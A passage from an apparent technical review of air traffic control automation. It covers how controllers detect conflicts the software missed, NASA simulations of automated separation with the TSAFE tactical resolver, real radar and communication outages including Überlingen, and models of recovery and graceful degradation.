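
The same problem arose when Rein and colleagues compared the threshold with the conflict probe, the tool that shows red and yellow alerts in US en-route centres. They used data from about 17,000 encounters, in which two aircraft came within 25 miles horizontally and 4,000 feet vertically of each other at the same time. The tool's reliability was above the interval when they counted every pair it had correctly left alone, and below the interval when they counted none of these pairs. They concluded that working controllers would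 have to help decide which pairs to count.

According to the FAA's list, only one of the 12 studies, Rovira and Parasuraman (2010), used certified controllers. In that study, the benefit of an aid depended on the type of mistake it made. One aid missed a third of the conflicts but raised no false alarms, and controllers did no better with it than without it (*d* = 0.07). Another found every conflict, and although a quarter of its alerts were false, it gave a moderate, statistically significant benefit (*d* = 0.49).

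An aid that finds two-thirds of the conflicts should help a controller who keeps looking as hard as before. If the effect size reflects how many conflicts the controllers found, the lack of any gain suggests that they caught fewer of the conflicts the aid missed than they would have caught unaided. For example, a controller who finds 90 per cent of conflicts alone would still find 90 per cent with the aid if they caught only 70 per cent of those it missed.

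False alarms can do more damage than misses. In another study in the FAA's collection, students performed a flight task with an aid that was 60 per cent reliable, and false alarms did far more damage (*d* = −2.23 and −2.37) than misses (*d* = −1.01 and 0.37). Almost half of that aid's alerts were false, compared with a quarter for the controllers' aid. Across all the studies, Rein and colleagues found no dependable relationship between the rate of false alarms and the benefit of an aid. The apparent relationship changed direction when they removed four extreme results.

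Comparing controllers with and without an aid shows whether the controller and the aid together find more conflicts than the controller alone, in traffic that one person can handle. The comparison is also of little use for assessing recovery in the denser traffic of automated separation assurance, where safety depends on *q*, the share of the software's misses that the controller catches.

### The first failure

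Most of these experiments probably overestimate *q*, because the participants knew that the aid would fail. Rein and colleagues included a study only if its participants had met the aid's errors in training or had at least heard that it was imperfect. This was reasonable, since they wanted people's expectations to be roughly right, but it means that their threshold doesn't cover a controller whose aid has worked for years and then misses a conflict.

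Thackray and Touchstone had also told the students in the 1989 experiment that the aid would probably miss a few conflicts, and that an important part of their task was to act as its backup. They thought these instructions might explain why the students stayed so alert. Even with that warning, and after less than half an hour with the aid, students took twice as long as the unaided group to find the first conflict that the aid missed.

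The failure rates are also unrealistically high. The aid in that experiment missed one match in twelve, and one of the aids in the 2010 study missed one conflict in three. Engineers testing the US conflict probe found so few complete misses that they counted late alerts as misses to have something to measure. A controller using such a tool might go a very long time between failures, which a two-hour session can't reproduce.

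A better test would give each controller a long run of reliable automation and then one failure without warning. Each controller can be surprised only once, because after the first failure they know the aid can miss a conflict and are on guard in later trials. The experiment therefore gets only one result per controller, caught or missed, and certified controllers are hard to recruit in large numbers.

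All 20 aided students caught the early miss, but the sample is too small to show that such oversights are rare. If 13.9 per cent of such students would fail to notice the miss, there would still be a one-in-twenty chance that all 20 in a group would notice it. The experiment therefore cannot rule out that about one student in seven would overlook it. To show with the same confidence that controllers overlook fewer than one first failure in a hundred, researchers would need to test about 300 controllers, and all of them would have to notice.

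## Can controllers resolve late conflicts in very dense traffic?

A controller who notices a missed conflict still has to resolve it, and in very dense traffic other aircraft may block the obvious manoeuvres. NASA's Ames Research Center tested this in simulations between 2007 and 2012. The system usually pointed out the conflict to the controller, so the simulations provide better evidence on choosing and sending a manoeuvre than on noticing that one is needed.

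### Ninety aircraft by hand

The first study, in 2007, compared people and software at resolving conflicts. *Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels* (Homola, 2008) describes an experiment in which each participant worked two en-route sectors alone for 30 minutes. The sectors together held about 30 aircraft at 1x, 60 at 2x and 90 at 3x. Because conflicts increase faster than traffic, Homola aimed for 8 conflicts per run at 1x, 32 at 2x and 72 at 3x. The two final 3x scenarios had 61 and 73.

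Even in the manual runs, the software detected conflicts up to 12 minutes ahead, and Homola told participants to trust it completely. It dimmed every aircraft that was not in conflict, coloured the others by urgency, and listed the conflicting pairs in order of time remaining. Participants used a planning tool to draft a new route and sent it by data link. They made no radio calls and had no other duties. In a second condition, the resolver also suggested a solution, which the participant could accept, change or reject. In a third, the resolver worked alone.

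| | 1x | 2x | 3x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts in a run | about 8 | about 32 | 61 or 73 |
| Losses of separation per run, person alone | 0.06 | 1.81 | 28.19 |
| Losses per run, person with suggestions | 0.06 | 0.56 | 4.13 |
| Losses per run, resolver alone | 0 | 1.00 | 3.50 |

At 3x traffic, people working without suggestions had nearly one loss of separation a minute. The jump in losses from 2x to 3x looks like the result of overload. At 2x, a conflict arrived about every 56 seconds, and people resolved nearly all of them. At 3x, one arrived about every 27 seconds. If all 28 losses in an average run were conflicts that the participant failed to resolve, people resolved about 39 of the 67 conflicts, or one every 46 seconds. This estimate is rough, because a resolution can also create a new conflict, but it suggests that the manual limit in this set-up lay between the two traffic levels.

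The suggestions seem to have raised that limit. In the FAA's 1992 simulation, controllers took about 18 seconds on average to evaluate a suggestion, well under 27 seconds. A radio exchange would bring the total to about 29 seconds, so one controller could not have kept up with 3x traffic by voice, even with a suggested solution to every conflict.

Only four of the nine participants were controllers, all retired and with over 20 years' experience. Four others were general aviation pilots who had recently graduated from a university aviation programme, and one was a student preparing for controller selection. Working controllers might have done better, but experience did not make 3x traffic manageable. Participants could abandon a run, and did so four times, always in 3x traffic without suggestions. One retired controller abandoned both of their runs in that condition. Homola had to exclude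 this person from much of the analysis, so the average of 28 losses probably makes the task look easier than it was.

The order of the runs is unlikely to explain the differences. Each participant worked each condition twice, and the second half of the schedule repeated the first half in reverse, so steady improvement with practice would have helped all the conditions about equally.

Homola excluded late conflicts, so the study provides little evidence on whether controllers can resolve them. When a conflict came within two minutes of loss of separation, it dropped off the list and the participant moved on to the next one. Homola did this to keep the comparison fair, since the resolver also stopped producing solutions at two minutes. The resolver working alone still had seven losses of separation in its two runs at 3x, despite having every conflict pointed out to it. In NASA's concept, late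 conflicts would pass to the tactical resolver and the controller.

### Three-quarters of the late conflicts

The next study, in July 2008, examined these late conflicts. Software on the ground separated aircraft in 2x and 3x traffic. Controllers handled short-term conflicts, scripted abnormal events, and pilots' requests that the software had deferred. In some runs the tactical resolver, TSAFE, helped with the short-term conflicts, and in others the controllers had to resolve them alone.

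In a 2010 review of the series, Homola and colleagues reported that the main resolver had resolved 98 per cent of its conflicts and that workload was generally low. Participating flight crews found 95 per cent of the trajectories they received acceptable. About 75 per cent of the short-term conflicts ended without a loss of separation, and this rate was about the same at 2x and 3x traffic.

This result is much better than the collapse at 3x in the first study because the controllers had far less to do. The researchers scripted about 2.25 short-term conflicts per 30-minute run, or one every 13 minutes, whereas the manual participants at 3x had one every 27 seconds. A controller with one urgent problem can give it full attention while the software keeps separating the other aircraft. The test resembles a missed conflict but not an outage, in which the software would stop resolving the other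 conflicts too.

Many of the conflicts that controllers failed to resolve first appeared less than a minute before loss of separation. In the head-on example, that would be too late for turning one aircraft to work, and would leave little or no time to turn both. Some of these failures were therefore probably impossible to prevent. The 75 per cent figure combines such conflicts with ones that a quick controller could resolve, so it would change if the scripted conflicts appeared earlier or later.

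The similar success rates at 2x and 3x may be consistent with the National Research Council's model, which predicts that denser traffic leaves less time. The researchers scripted the conflicts, so denser traffic did not necessarily make them appear later. Denser traffic could still take away escape routes, but the result suggests that controllers usually found a way out even at 3x. The experiment was too small to rule out a substantial effect of density.

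Six controllers took part, but the analysis covers only three. If each of the three worked one run in each combination of traffic level and TSAFE support, there would be 12 runs and 27 short-term conflicts. Resolving 20 of the 27 would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from a little over half to nearly nine in ten. Each traffic level would have only 13 or 14 conflicts, so a fall from 90 per cent at 2x to 60 per cent at 3x could easily be due to chance. Three people are also too few to show how much controllers differ from one another.

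The conflicts were also far more frequent than in real operations, so the controllers had reason to expect them. The 75 per cent is therefore best read as the performance of a few alert controllers handling one emergency at a time.

### What controllers do with little time

*Human/automation response strategies in tactical conflict situations* (Homola, Mercer and colleagues, 2009) examined how controllers handled two of the scripted conflicts. Without TSAFE, controllers tended to make a single heading or altitude change. With TSAFE active, they tended to add their own manoeuvres to the turn TSAFE had issued, and they more often moved both aircraft rather than one.

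Both strategies make sense. A controller working alone who turns both aircraft has to work out and send two instructions, one after the other. When TSAFE has already turned one aircraft, the controller can spend the remaining time on the other. In the head-on example, moving the second aircraft gains about 35 seconds. But this only works if the two manoeuvres complement each other, and in some cases the controller's and TSAFE's turns worked against each other.

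A controller's turn and a TSAFE turn can cancel each other out. Suppose two airliners 19.3 miles apart are flying toward each other at the same altitude and speed, one north and one south. The controller turns the northbound aircraft 30 degrees to its right, and at the same moment TSAFE turns the southbound aircraft 30 degrees to its left, so both turn toward the east. Either turn alone would produce the required 5-mile gap. Together they produce no gap, because both aircraft move east at the same speed and meet a few miles east of where they would have met without turning. If one turn starts ten seconds before the other, the aircraft pass about two-thirds of a mile apart.

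A controller may not see the mistake in time, because a turn takes many seconds to show in the track data. The controller and TSAFE may each act on outdated tracks unless the display immediately shows what TSAFE has sent and TSAFE takes account of what the controller has just sent. The controller can reduce the risk by changing the second aircraft's altitude, because an altitude change cannot cancel a turn.

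Homola and colleagues concluded that the air traffic control service needs final authority over TSAFE's manoeuvres. They also stressed that controllers have to be aware of the surrounding traffic to make safe decisions so quickly. If TSAFE has to wait for approval, it can't send its turn until the controller decides, and the slowest decisions in the FAA's simulation would have missed the deadline in the head-on example even with two minutes' notice. If TSAFE instead sends its turn unless the controller stops it, the turn goes out on time, but a slow controller may be unable to prevent a bad one.

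### Late conflicts in busier and longer runs

Late conflicts can arise without a software fault or a script, for example when an aircraft unexpectedly leaves its planned path. *Algorithm and Operational Concept for Resolving Short-Range Conflicts*, a paper on the design of tactical resolution, treats a conflict that appears close to loss of separation as a sign that the first layer of detection and resolution has probably failed. The paper expects such conflicts to be infrequent, but NASA's simulations in early 2010 suggest otherwise for dense traffic.

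Homola and colleagues reported 16 half-hour runs from that study, each with four sectors. Active FAA managers who were current on radar and recently retired controllers worked traffic at about 1.5x and 2x. The main resolver sent most solutions itself, but controllers decided on any that would turn an aircraft more than 31 degrees or change its altitude by more than 2,200 feet. TSAFE, which could turn one or both aircraft, sent its turns two minutes before loss of separation instead of 90 seconds, so controllers had at most a minute to act first.

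TSAFE's turns made up 12 to 16 per cent of resolutions sent at 1.5x and 22 to 24 per cent at 2x. Its share of conflicts would be somewhat lower, since it could turn both aircraft in a pair, but these last-minute conflicts would still be hard to call infrequent. More than half of the turns were in one small sector where climbing and descending aircraft crossed level traffic, although two other sectors held more aircraft.

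Homola and colleagues put the share of conflicts resolved at over 99 per cent. Counting every loss of separation gives a slightly lower figure, because there were 20 losses for about 1,370 conflicts. Eighteen were at 2x. Relative to the number of conflicts, losses were about five times as common at 2x as at 1.5x:

- **1.5x:** two losses for about 510 conflicts, or 0.4 per cent.
- **2x:** 18 losses for about 860 conflicts, or 2.1 per cent.

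Traffic density mattered here, unlike in the 2008 study. The two results are compatible, since higher density can produce more late conflicts without making any particular one harder to resolve. The studies also covered different density ranges, and the small 2008 study could have missed an effect. Controllers rated the operation safe 91 per cent of the time at 1.5x and 68 per cent at 2x. One said that the number of simultaneous conflicts mattered more than the amount of traffic.

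The same study included longer runs to see what happens when people supervise the software for hours. Prevot, Homola and colleagues (2011), in *Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints*, describe four afternoons on which 12 controllers, overseen by three managers, worked eight sectors for three hours. The controllers worked one-hour shifts with half-hour breaks. On two afternoons the traffic came to 2,216 aircraft, and on the other two to 3,060. Controllers also had to guide flights around storms and deliver arrivals on schedule. At the busiest moment, one sector held 62 aircraft, while the FAA's alert level for these sectors was 18.

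The researchers scripted 1,450 losses of separation across the four afternoons, meaning that this many would have happened if nobody had intervened. The controllers and software between them let 42 losses happen. This count leaves out losses that lasted less than 12 seconds. For each loss, the researchers reviewed the video and radio recordings and assigned one or more causes. Converted from their percentages, the numbers are:

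| Cause | Losses, out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Software detected the conflict at the last minute or not at all | 27 |
| Secondary conflict after a TSAFE turn | 10 |
| Shortcoming in the main resolver or the planning tool | 8 |
| Controller and software sent resolutions that clashed | 5 |
| Controller's error or judgement | 5 |
| Mistake by someone playing a pilot | 2 |

Detection was by far the largest problem. Of the 42 losses, 33 involved climbing or descending aircraft, which fits the difficulty of predicting where such aircraft will be. Most losses in which the aircraft stayed more than 3 miles apart came from detection problems. Prevot and colleagues thought the software could probably avoid these by counting a pair as a conflict at somewhat more than 5 miles. However, each extra predicted conflict means another manoeuvre in already crowded airspace. In randomly crossing level traffic, the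 number of predicted conflicts grows in proportion to this distance, so using 6 miles instead of 5 would add about a fifth.

The secondary conflicts show that a successful TSAFE turn does not end the emergency. Because the turn is open-ended, the software can then only project the aircraft along its current path, and in the 2010 set-up it looked five minutes ahead. The controller has to plan a new route and send it before the aircraft comes into conflict with another. At 2x, where TSAFE issued almost a quarter of the resolutions, controllers often had to do this. It was also the task they most wanted to hand over, and they included it on 12 of the 13 occasions when they named tasks for the software.

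Controllers and software still disagreed in 2010, and their clashing resolutions caused five losses of separation. In the discussion after the study, one participant said that the two "fought against each other at times". Detection failures, problems after TSAFE turns and controllers' errors of judgement were also among the causes of the most severe losses. Prevot and colleagues concluded that researchers needed to work out more carefully who should do what in a short-term conflict.

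The 42 losses were only about 3 per cent of the conflicts, but they were very frequent compared with losses in real traffic. Thirty-four of them brought the aircraft within 4.5 miles of each other, or about one for every 310 flights in the simulation. According to Homola's thesis, the FAA counted 681 of the more serious operational errors in 2005, in a system that handled roughly 46 million aircraft a year, or about one for every 68,000. The comparison is loose, because the FAA's figure covers only the more serious errors and the simulation deliberately included many conflicts, but the simulated rate was about 200 times higher. Faults in the prototype software under test explain most of the losses.

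### Long shifts and passive controllers

The long runs could also have shown whether hours of supervising the software made controllers slower to step in. Of the 42 losses, 10 came in the first hour, 12 in the second and 20 in the third. With so few losses, this split could easily have arisen by chance, and the first hour also had fewer aircraft. Thirteen losses fell in the first ten minutes or last three minutes of a controller's hour-long shift, compared with about nine if losses were spread evenly over the shift. Handovers between controllers may well increase the risk, but a difference this small is weak evidence for it.

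Controllers' ratings of the operation fell during the afternoon. About 25 per cent of responses rated it "uncontrollable" after the third hour, compared with 16 per cent after the first two. Reported workload depended mainly on storms and schedules, and hardly on the number of aircraft. Controllers described the work as "dull and boring" after quiet stretches, when they said they never had to step in, and as intense after stormy ones.

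Even in the half-hour runs, controllers sent 14 to 20 per cent of the early resolutions themselves at 1.5x traffic and 21 to 25 per cent at 2x. The share rose because the software referred more conflicts to them as traffic grew. This work gave them regular practice and a reason to look at the traffic. As the main resolver improves, it will refer fewer conflicts to controllers, who will get less practice before a difficult one arrives.

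Many controllers wanted a larger part in resolving urgent conflicts. When asked after the third hour which tasks they would rather do themselves, they included short-term conflicts on 8 of the 17 occasions when they named any task. None asked for the software to wait longer before solving such a conflict. They may have wanted to control the manoeuvre while keeping the automatic turn as protection, which is close to the rule under which TSAFE acts unless the controller stops it.

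In 2012, NASA compared four stages of automation. In the most advanced, the software issued both early and last-minute resolutions and alerted controllers to exceptional circumstances. Mercer (2014) used conflict resolution data to study how controllers and the software interacted. A further series of three studies tested parts of the job separately. *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, by Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, covers the second.

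### If the resolver stopped at 3x

None of the 2007, 2008 and 2010 simulations included a total outage at 3x traffic. The 2007 manual runs came closest, but they removed only the resolver. Controllers still had conflict detection, the sorted conflict list, the planning tool and the data link, and they averaged 28 losses of separation in half an hour.

That number may be too high for a real outage because one person, often not a trained controller, was handling two sectors, while a real facility could call in more staff and stop aircraft from entering. It could also be too low, because the participants had worked the traffic by hand from the start and knew the run would be manual. A controller who takes over midway would first have to build up the traffic picture.

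In the 2007 set-up, the resolver dealt with conflicts up to eight minutes before loss of separation. If it had resolved everything inside that window when it failed, the first unresolved conflict would be about eight minutes from loss of separation, and others would follow every 25 to 30 seconds. If the detection software still worked, the controller could use those eight minutes to start on the conflicts ahead, resolving about ten at the rate people managed in 2007, one every 46 seconds. But new conflicts would arise faster than one person could resolve them, so this head start would be gone in about ten more minutes unless other staff took some of the aircraft or traffic managers cut the flow.

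Late detection would shorten the eight minutes, because some conflicts would need resolving before they reached the resolver. If the detection software had failed too, the controller would have to find the conflicts as well as resolve them. Ninety aircraft make 4,005 pairs. The controller could rule out many of them at a glance by altitude, but checking every pair at one per second would take more than an hour.

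## What happens when a whole system goes down?

In NASA's simulations, the software made mistakes but never stopped completely. Real control centres sometimes lose whole systems, usually through a power fault, a software error or a broken communication line. Most of these failures are easy to notice, but it is hard to keep aircraft apart with whatever still works and then return to normal without causing a second problem.

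### How staff recover from equipment failure

Shorrock and Straeter (2004) studied this problem for EUROCONTROL in *Managing System Disturbances in ATM*. They reviewed research from aviation and other industries and interviewed 31 people at four European centres, 17 from air traffic control and 14 from engineering. They excluded one interview with a military controller to keep the rest comparable. Only one interviewee came from the fourth centre, so most of the findings come from the other three.

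From this material they built a framework and a tool, the Recovery from Automation Failure Tool (RAFT). A group uses RAFT to predict how staff would cope if a particular function failed. The group considers the working context, such as traffic load, procedures, training and staffing, and follows the failure from its cause to its outcome. The example in the right-hand column, a failure of the software that merges data from several radars, comes from the interviews.

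| Stage | What the group works out | If the merged radar picture fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Which error, outside event or earlier fault could start it | For instance, a software fault |
| Problem | What breaks, and which function the controller loses | Every radar picture freezes under a yellow cross |
| Effects and exposure | How badly the service suffers, for how long and for how many aircraft | All aircraft in the area; no short-term conflict alert |
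| Recovery | Who notices, who understands, who acts | Controllers switch to a single radar while engineers repair the software |
| Outcome | Whether the repair worked or caused new trouble | Staff watch the restored picture before trusting it |

RAFT distinguishes a technical failure from a functional disturbance, which is the loss or faulty performance of something the controller uses. Centres duplicate their equipment, so most technical failures don't affect the controller. During recovery, controllers keep the aircraft safe while engineers find and repair the fault. If the first attempt fails and time remains, they try again. A repair can also break something else, and recovery then starts over with a new cause.

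The framework contains no response times or probabilities, so its predictions are only as good as the group's judgement. Shorrock and Straeter proposed checking the predictions against measured recoveries in simulators or real operations.

The interviews showed that centres had prepared unevenly for system failures. Only two had written procedures for them. One of these had a "fallback brief" for each failure identified in its safety assessment, with separate versions for controllers and supervisors. At another centre, trainers told newer controllers that a total loss of radar was impossible and did not teach them to handle one. Controllers at a third centre had often seen total radar losses before a more reliable system arrived.

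Two centres had also stopped teaching newer controllers procedural control, which separates aircraft without radar by assigned heights and pilots' position reports. One centre had just enough staff to fill its working positions, which made it hard to release anyone for simulator training.

A written procedure for a specific failure does not help a controller who has yet to work out what has failed. Shorrock and Straeter borrowed a distinction from the nuclear industry between event-based procedures, which cover a known failure, such as the loss of one kind of radar, and symptom-based procedures, which cover an observation whose cause is unclear, such as an aircraft that does not follow an instruction. That can happen when the system swaps the labels of two aircraft on the display, so that the wrong crew appears to respond. Shorrock and Straeter expected failures of this kind, where the data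 look credible but are wrong, to make up a growing share of disturbances, because hardware was becoming more reliable and centres were using more software.

Controllers told the interviewers that system failures had not led to any loss of separation. However, the group was small and had seen few failures, and some of the failures they described happened in light traffic.

### Measuring the conditions for recovery

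In *Recovery from equipment failures in ATC*, an Imperial College London group (Subotic, Ochieng and Straeter, 2007) combined a review of several industries with controller interviews to identify the contextual conditions that affect recovery. They wanted to use these conditions in human reliability assessment, a family of methods for estimating how likely a person is to make an error in a given task and setting.

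In *Controller recovery from equipment failures in air traffic control*, Subotic, Schuster and colleagues (2014) defined the recovery context by 20 Recovery Influencing Factors. They used these to calculate a single figure, the Recovery Context Indicator, which they validated in simulation exercises at one centre. A centre could use it to compare the same failure under different conditions, for example with and without a refresher course, and see which change helps most. But a single figure may hide a decisive weakness, since good training cannot make up for a failed radio. It is also unclear whether the method works at other centres, where equipment and staffing differ.

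### A simulated radar failure

Simulations of outages are rare. Shorrock and Straeter describe one by Low and Donohoe (2001), who ran emergency training exercises on two London terminal sectors over three days, in medium to heavy traffic. The controllers lost either the whole radar picture or only secondary radar, which supplies each aircraft's call sign and height, so that they saw only unlabelled positions. Low and Donohoe tracked the controllers' eye movements and tested what they knew about the traffic.

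Controllers searched the display more slowly after losing the labels. They concentrated on the area around Heathrow and Gatwick and paid little or no attention to the rest. After losing the radar picture, they kept scanning the blank screen for a while in much the same pattern. Their knowledge of the traffic became less accurate as the failure went on, mainly because they lost track of where aircraft were. Remembered positions go out of date quickly because an aircraft flying at 250 knots covers the 3-mile terminal separation minimum in 43 seconds.

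These controllers had been separating the aircraft themselves until the failure, when they lost information. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about controllers who lose software that had been finding and resolving conflicts for them.

### Real outages

Shorrock and Straeter also collected short accounts of real failures:

| Where | What staff lost | How long | What they used instead |
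|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle en-route centre, January 1999 | Radar displays, their backup, and the main communication system | Over 30 minutes for communications, 45 to 75 for radar | Emergency radios and paper strips |
| Sydney, July 2000 | Main and backup power | 2 minutes, plus 10 to restart the computers | Pilots talked to each other and flew preset holding patterns |
| A European centre | All radar | 100 seconds | Nothing special; it was early morning |
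| A European centre | Sixty lines, including landlines to airports and backup radios | 6 to 8 hours | Direct-dial numbers that supervisors gave out |

Restoring a system can take far longer than the fault itself. At Seattle, the power dropped for less than a second during a routine test, but the computers had to restart and recalibrate. Controllers could offer a limited service within a few minutes because the emergency radios had their own wiring. At West Drayton, near London, flight data processing failed for several hours in June 2000. Engineers had changed some settings two days earlier to improve flight strip printing, and the change exposed a hidden software error. They found the cause fairly soon, but linked systems had also failed and staff had to rebuild the data in them.

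Backups can also depend on the component that fails. New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission examined a failure at the Christchurch centre in which software maintenance on the communication network triggered the loss of every VHF radio channel in one sector. The channels were supposed to be independent, but the network's design had compromised that independence.

In September 2007, a communication failure at the Memphis en-route centre took out many phone lines and radio channels and much of the radar coverage (Gariel and Feron, 2008, *Graceful Degradation of Air Traffic Operations*). The failure stopped operations for two hours. About 200 aircraft were in the centre's airspace when it began.

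Controllers who handle arrivals at Newark, near New York, had similar problems. They work in Philadelphia and depend on data lines from New York. They lost radar and radio for about 90 seconds on 28 April 2025, and again before dawn on 9 May. For most of each outage, crews could only continue on their last instructions, watch for other traffic and rely on their collision avoidance systems. An aircraft at 250 knots covers about six miles in 90 seconds, twice the minimum separation in terminal airspace. Some controllers took trauma leave after the April failure. The FAA, which was also dealing with a runway closure and a staff shortage, later capped arrivals at 28 an hour. Normal service took months to return.

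The record of recovery is good overall. In 1997 the National Research Council said that redundant components and smooth communication had generally let the US system recover from failures without accident, and it warned planners not to destroy these strengths. An undated notice to air navigation providers, *ANSP Preparation for Emergency, Degraded modes of Operation and Unusual Situations*, reports that staff at several European centres handled sudden failures of voice or flight data systems without jeopardising safety. The notice was meant to encourage preparation, so it is not a full count of outages and their results. In these recoveries, controllers were already separating the traffic themselves when the systems failed.

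### Überlingen

A partial failure can be more dangerous than a total one because traffic keeps arriving. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter collided at about 35,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board.

The Zurich centre was controlling both aircraft while technicians worked on its equipment. German investigators found that the radar system was in a fallback mode that did not show the short-term conflict alert on the display. The main telephone system was also out of service. While his colleague rested, one controller was covering two workstations and giving much of his attention to a late arrival at another airport. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw an alert on their own system and tried to warn Zurich, but could not get through.

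Forty-three seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev to descend. An altitude change has to begin about 50 seconds before loss of separation, and aircraft crossing at right angles at airliner speeds lose separation roughly 25 seconds before they would collide. He was therefore about half a minute too late to preserve separation, although the descent could still have prevented the collision. Gariel and Feron note that the controller and the airborne collision avoidance system then gave contradictory orders. The Tupolev's system called for a climb, but its crew followed the controller and descended, while the freighter descended as its own system directed.

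The controller still had a working radar display and radio, but he had lost the software that would have pointed out the conflict, the telephone line that could have carried a warning and the help of a colleague. He also did not know that the visual alert was off. His remaining task resembled the one in the missed-conflict experiments. But unlike a controller supervising automated separation assurance, he had been separating the traffic himself, and the sky was nearly empty.

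### Losing radar and losing the resolver

Without radar, controllers know only each aircraft's last recorded position and whatever pilots report, so they have to increase the spacing between aircraft. Without radio, they can see a conflict but cannot tell anyone to turn. If only the separation software fails, they can see and talk to every aircraft but have to find and resolve conflicts themselves.

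Losing the radar picture usually disables the tools that depend on it. At one of the EUROCONTROL centres, the short-term conflict alert stopped whenever the merged radar picture did. Automated separation assurance would have the same weakness, because a resolver cannot compute trajectories without aircraft positions. A resolver can also fail while the radar works normally.

If data link fails, the controller can use radio. Shorrock and Straeter expected centres to need radio in emergencies even after data link takes over routine messages. But going back to voice would take time. At 11 seconds for each instruction and reply, a controller can handle at most five or six exchanges a minute, and a crew that had been receiving its changes by data link would have to be on the right frequency.

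### Stopping the traffic

The usual response to a major outage is to stop aircraft from entering the affected airspace. When flight data processing fails at one of the EUROCONTROL centres, managers tell neighbouring centres, set the permitted inbound flow to zero and recall all staff to the control room. If the system is not back within six minutes, they declare manual operations. Controllers then work in pairs, with one giving instructions and the other writing strips and coordinating. Managers raise the flow in steps as the control room becomes stable. If controllers need more space between aircraft, they can use emergency vertical separation of 500 feet, half the usual minimum.

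Stopping the flow helps the aircraft already inside only gradually. In the earlier example, a sector holds 20 aircraft and takes 12 minutes to cross, with one entering every 36 seconds. If entries stop at once, 10 aircraft are left after six minutes and none after 12. The number of aircraft pairs falls faster, from 190 to 45 in the first six minutes. In randomly crossing traffic, the rate of conflicts is roughly proportional to the square of the number of aircraft. After *t* minutes, the rate would be about (1 − *t*/12)² of its normal value, which averages one third over the 12 minutes, so the controller would face about a third of the conflicts that normal traffic would produce.

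Seven-eighths of those remaining conflicts would occur in the first six minutes, while the controller is still working out what has failed. Any delay in stopping inbound traffic adds to the load. If neighbouring sectors take three minutes to stop it, five more aircraft enter.

Automated separation assurance could do better here than manual control. If a resolver like NASA's had resolved every conflict in its time window before failing, the first unresolved conflict would be about eight minutes away. If aircraft stopped entering the airspace when the resolver failed, two-thirds of those inside would leave before then. Even at the 3x density that overwhelmed people working manually, the remaining third should produce less than one conflict on average. If stopping entries took three minutes, the average would be about two.

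This calculation assumes that every prediction was correct and every aircraft keeps to its route. Climbing aircraft often do not climb as predicted, and an aircraft that has just made a TSAFE turn has no complete route to follow. In traffic that dense, the neighbouring sectors may also have no room for the aircraft they must hold back, especially if they use the same software. If the radar has failed too, nobody can check that the routes are still clear.

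Restarting the system can require a second traffic restriction. At the EUROCONTROL centre, switching from handwritten strips back to electronic ones gave controllers a high workload. Managers might have to cut traffic below the level controllers had reached working manually, if necessary by again stopping new aircraft from entering until few enough remained to make the switch. Even with the link restored, full recovery might have to wait until late at night.

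### A mathematical model of graceful degradation

Clearing an aircraft's path before a failure is an established way to keep the aircraft safe when the failure happens. Gariel and Feron give the example of departures, where a crew receives a complete collision-free path before take-off and can follow it even if the radio fails. They use the term "graceful degradation" for a system's ability to keep operating safely as its equipment fails. They study whether a given pattern of traffic has this property when aircraft positions become uncertain.

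The model draws a circle around each aircraft. The circles must not overlap, so two aircraft with circles of radius *r* have to stay 2*r* apart. While satellite-based surveillance works, the radius is 1.5 miles. When it fails at time zero, the circle grows at a constant rate until it reaches 2.5 miles, the size that backup radar can support:

*r*(*t*) = 1.5 + *ṙt*, up to a maximum of 2.5 miles

The growth rate *ṙ* is either the uncertainty in the aircraft's speed or its speed multiplied by the sine of the uncertainty in its heading, whichever is larger. For an aircraft at 200 knots with 5 degrees of uncertainty in heading, *ṙ* is 0.29 miles a minute. The required gap between two such aircraft therefore rises from 3 miles to 5 in about three and a half minutes.

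Gariel and Feron applied this to eight aircraft heading for a single merge point near an airport. All flew at 200 knots, each 3.5 miles farther from the merge point than the one ahead. A computer gave each aircraft one new heading, choosing the set of headings that kept every pair far enough apart with the smallest total change. The aircraft in each of the 28 pairs can pass each other on either side, so the program uses yes-or-no variables to choose the side. It uses straight-line approximations for the curved limits.

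The researchers varied the arrival pattern from a nearly single line, as in current practice, to a cone up to 60 degrees wide, which resembles Free Flight. They generated 1,650 random cases and recorded the average turn per aircraft that each required. The worst case required an average turn of 10.6 degrees among the narrowest patterns and 14.2 degrees, about a third more, among the widest.

The first figure comes from the geometry of a single line of aircraft. Aircraft 3.5 miles apart have half a mile more than the required separation when surveillance fails, but the requirement grows by that much in about 52 seconds. Since they all fly at the same speed, they can widen the gap only by turning. If alternate aircraft turn left and right by about 10 degrees each, neighbours move apart just fast enough to maintain the required separation.

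Aircraft arriving on different bearings start farther apart, which gives them more time, but their paths converge. Two consecutive aircraft at opposite edges of a 60-degree cone would pass about 3 miles apart if both flew straight on, compared with 3.5 miles for aircraft in a line, so they need a larger correction to reach 5 miles.

Gariel and Feron concluded that the wide pattern does not degrade significantly more than the narrow one. However, they compared the worst case in each group, which can change with the random sample, and they acknowledged irregularities in their sampling. The spacing between aircraft probably matters more than the shape of the pattern. A single line with 5-mile gaps would need no turns, because it already meets the requirement for backup radar. Better surveillance lets planners put aircraft closer together, which uses up the extra distance that would protect them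 if the surveillance failed.

Recovery is easier in the model than it would be in a control room, because all the aircraft fly at the same height and speed and a computer that is still working chooses the headings. Gariel and Feron warned that a person managing the conflicts might get different results. A controller would have to work out eight turns and send them by voice. At 11 seconds each, the radio calls alone would take almost 90 seconds, and the first pairs in the line were too close after 52 seconds.

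## How quickly does awareness of the traffic fade and return?

In the real outages, controllers were already separating the traffic when the equipment failed, so they began the recovery with a fairly good idea of where the aircraft were. A controller who has been supervising a resolver may know much less at that point. Controllers call this knowledge "the picture", and researchers call it situation awareness. Several experiments have found that controllers know less about traffic they watch than about traffic they control. None measured how many minutes it takes to lose the picture or get it back, although a few results put rough limits on both.

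### How researchers measure awareness

A common definition of awareness, by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. For a controller, these might be knowing an aircraft's height, whether it is following its last instruction, and whether it will conflict with another aircraft.

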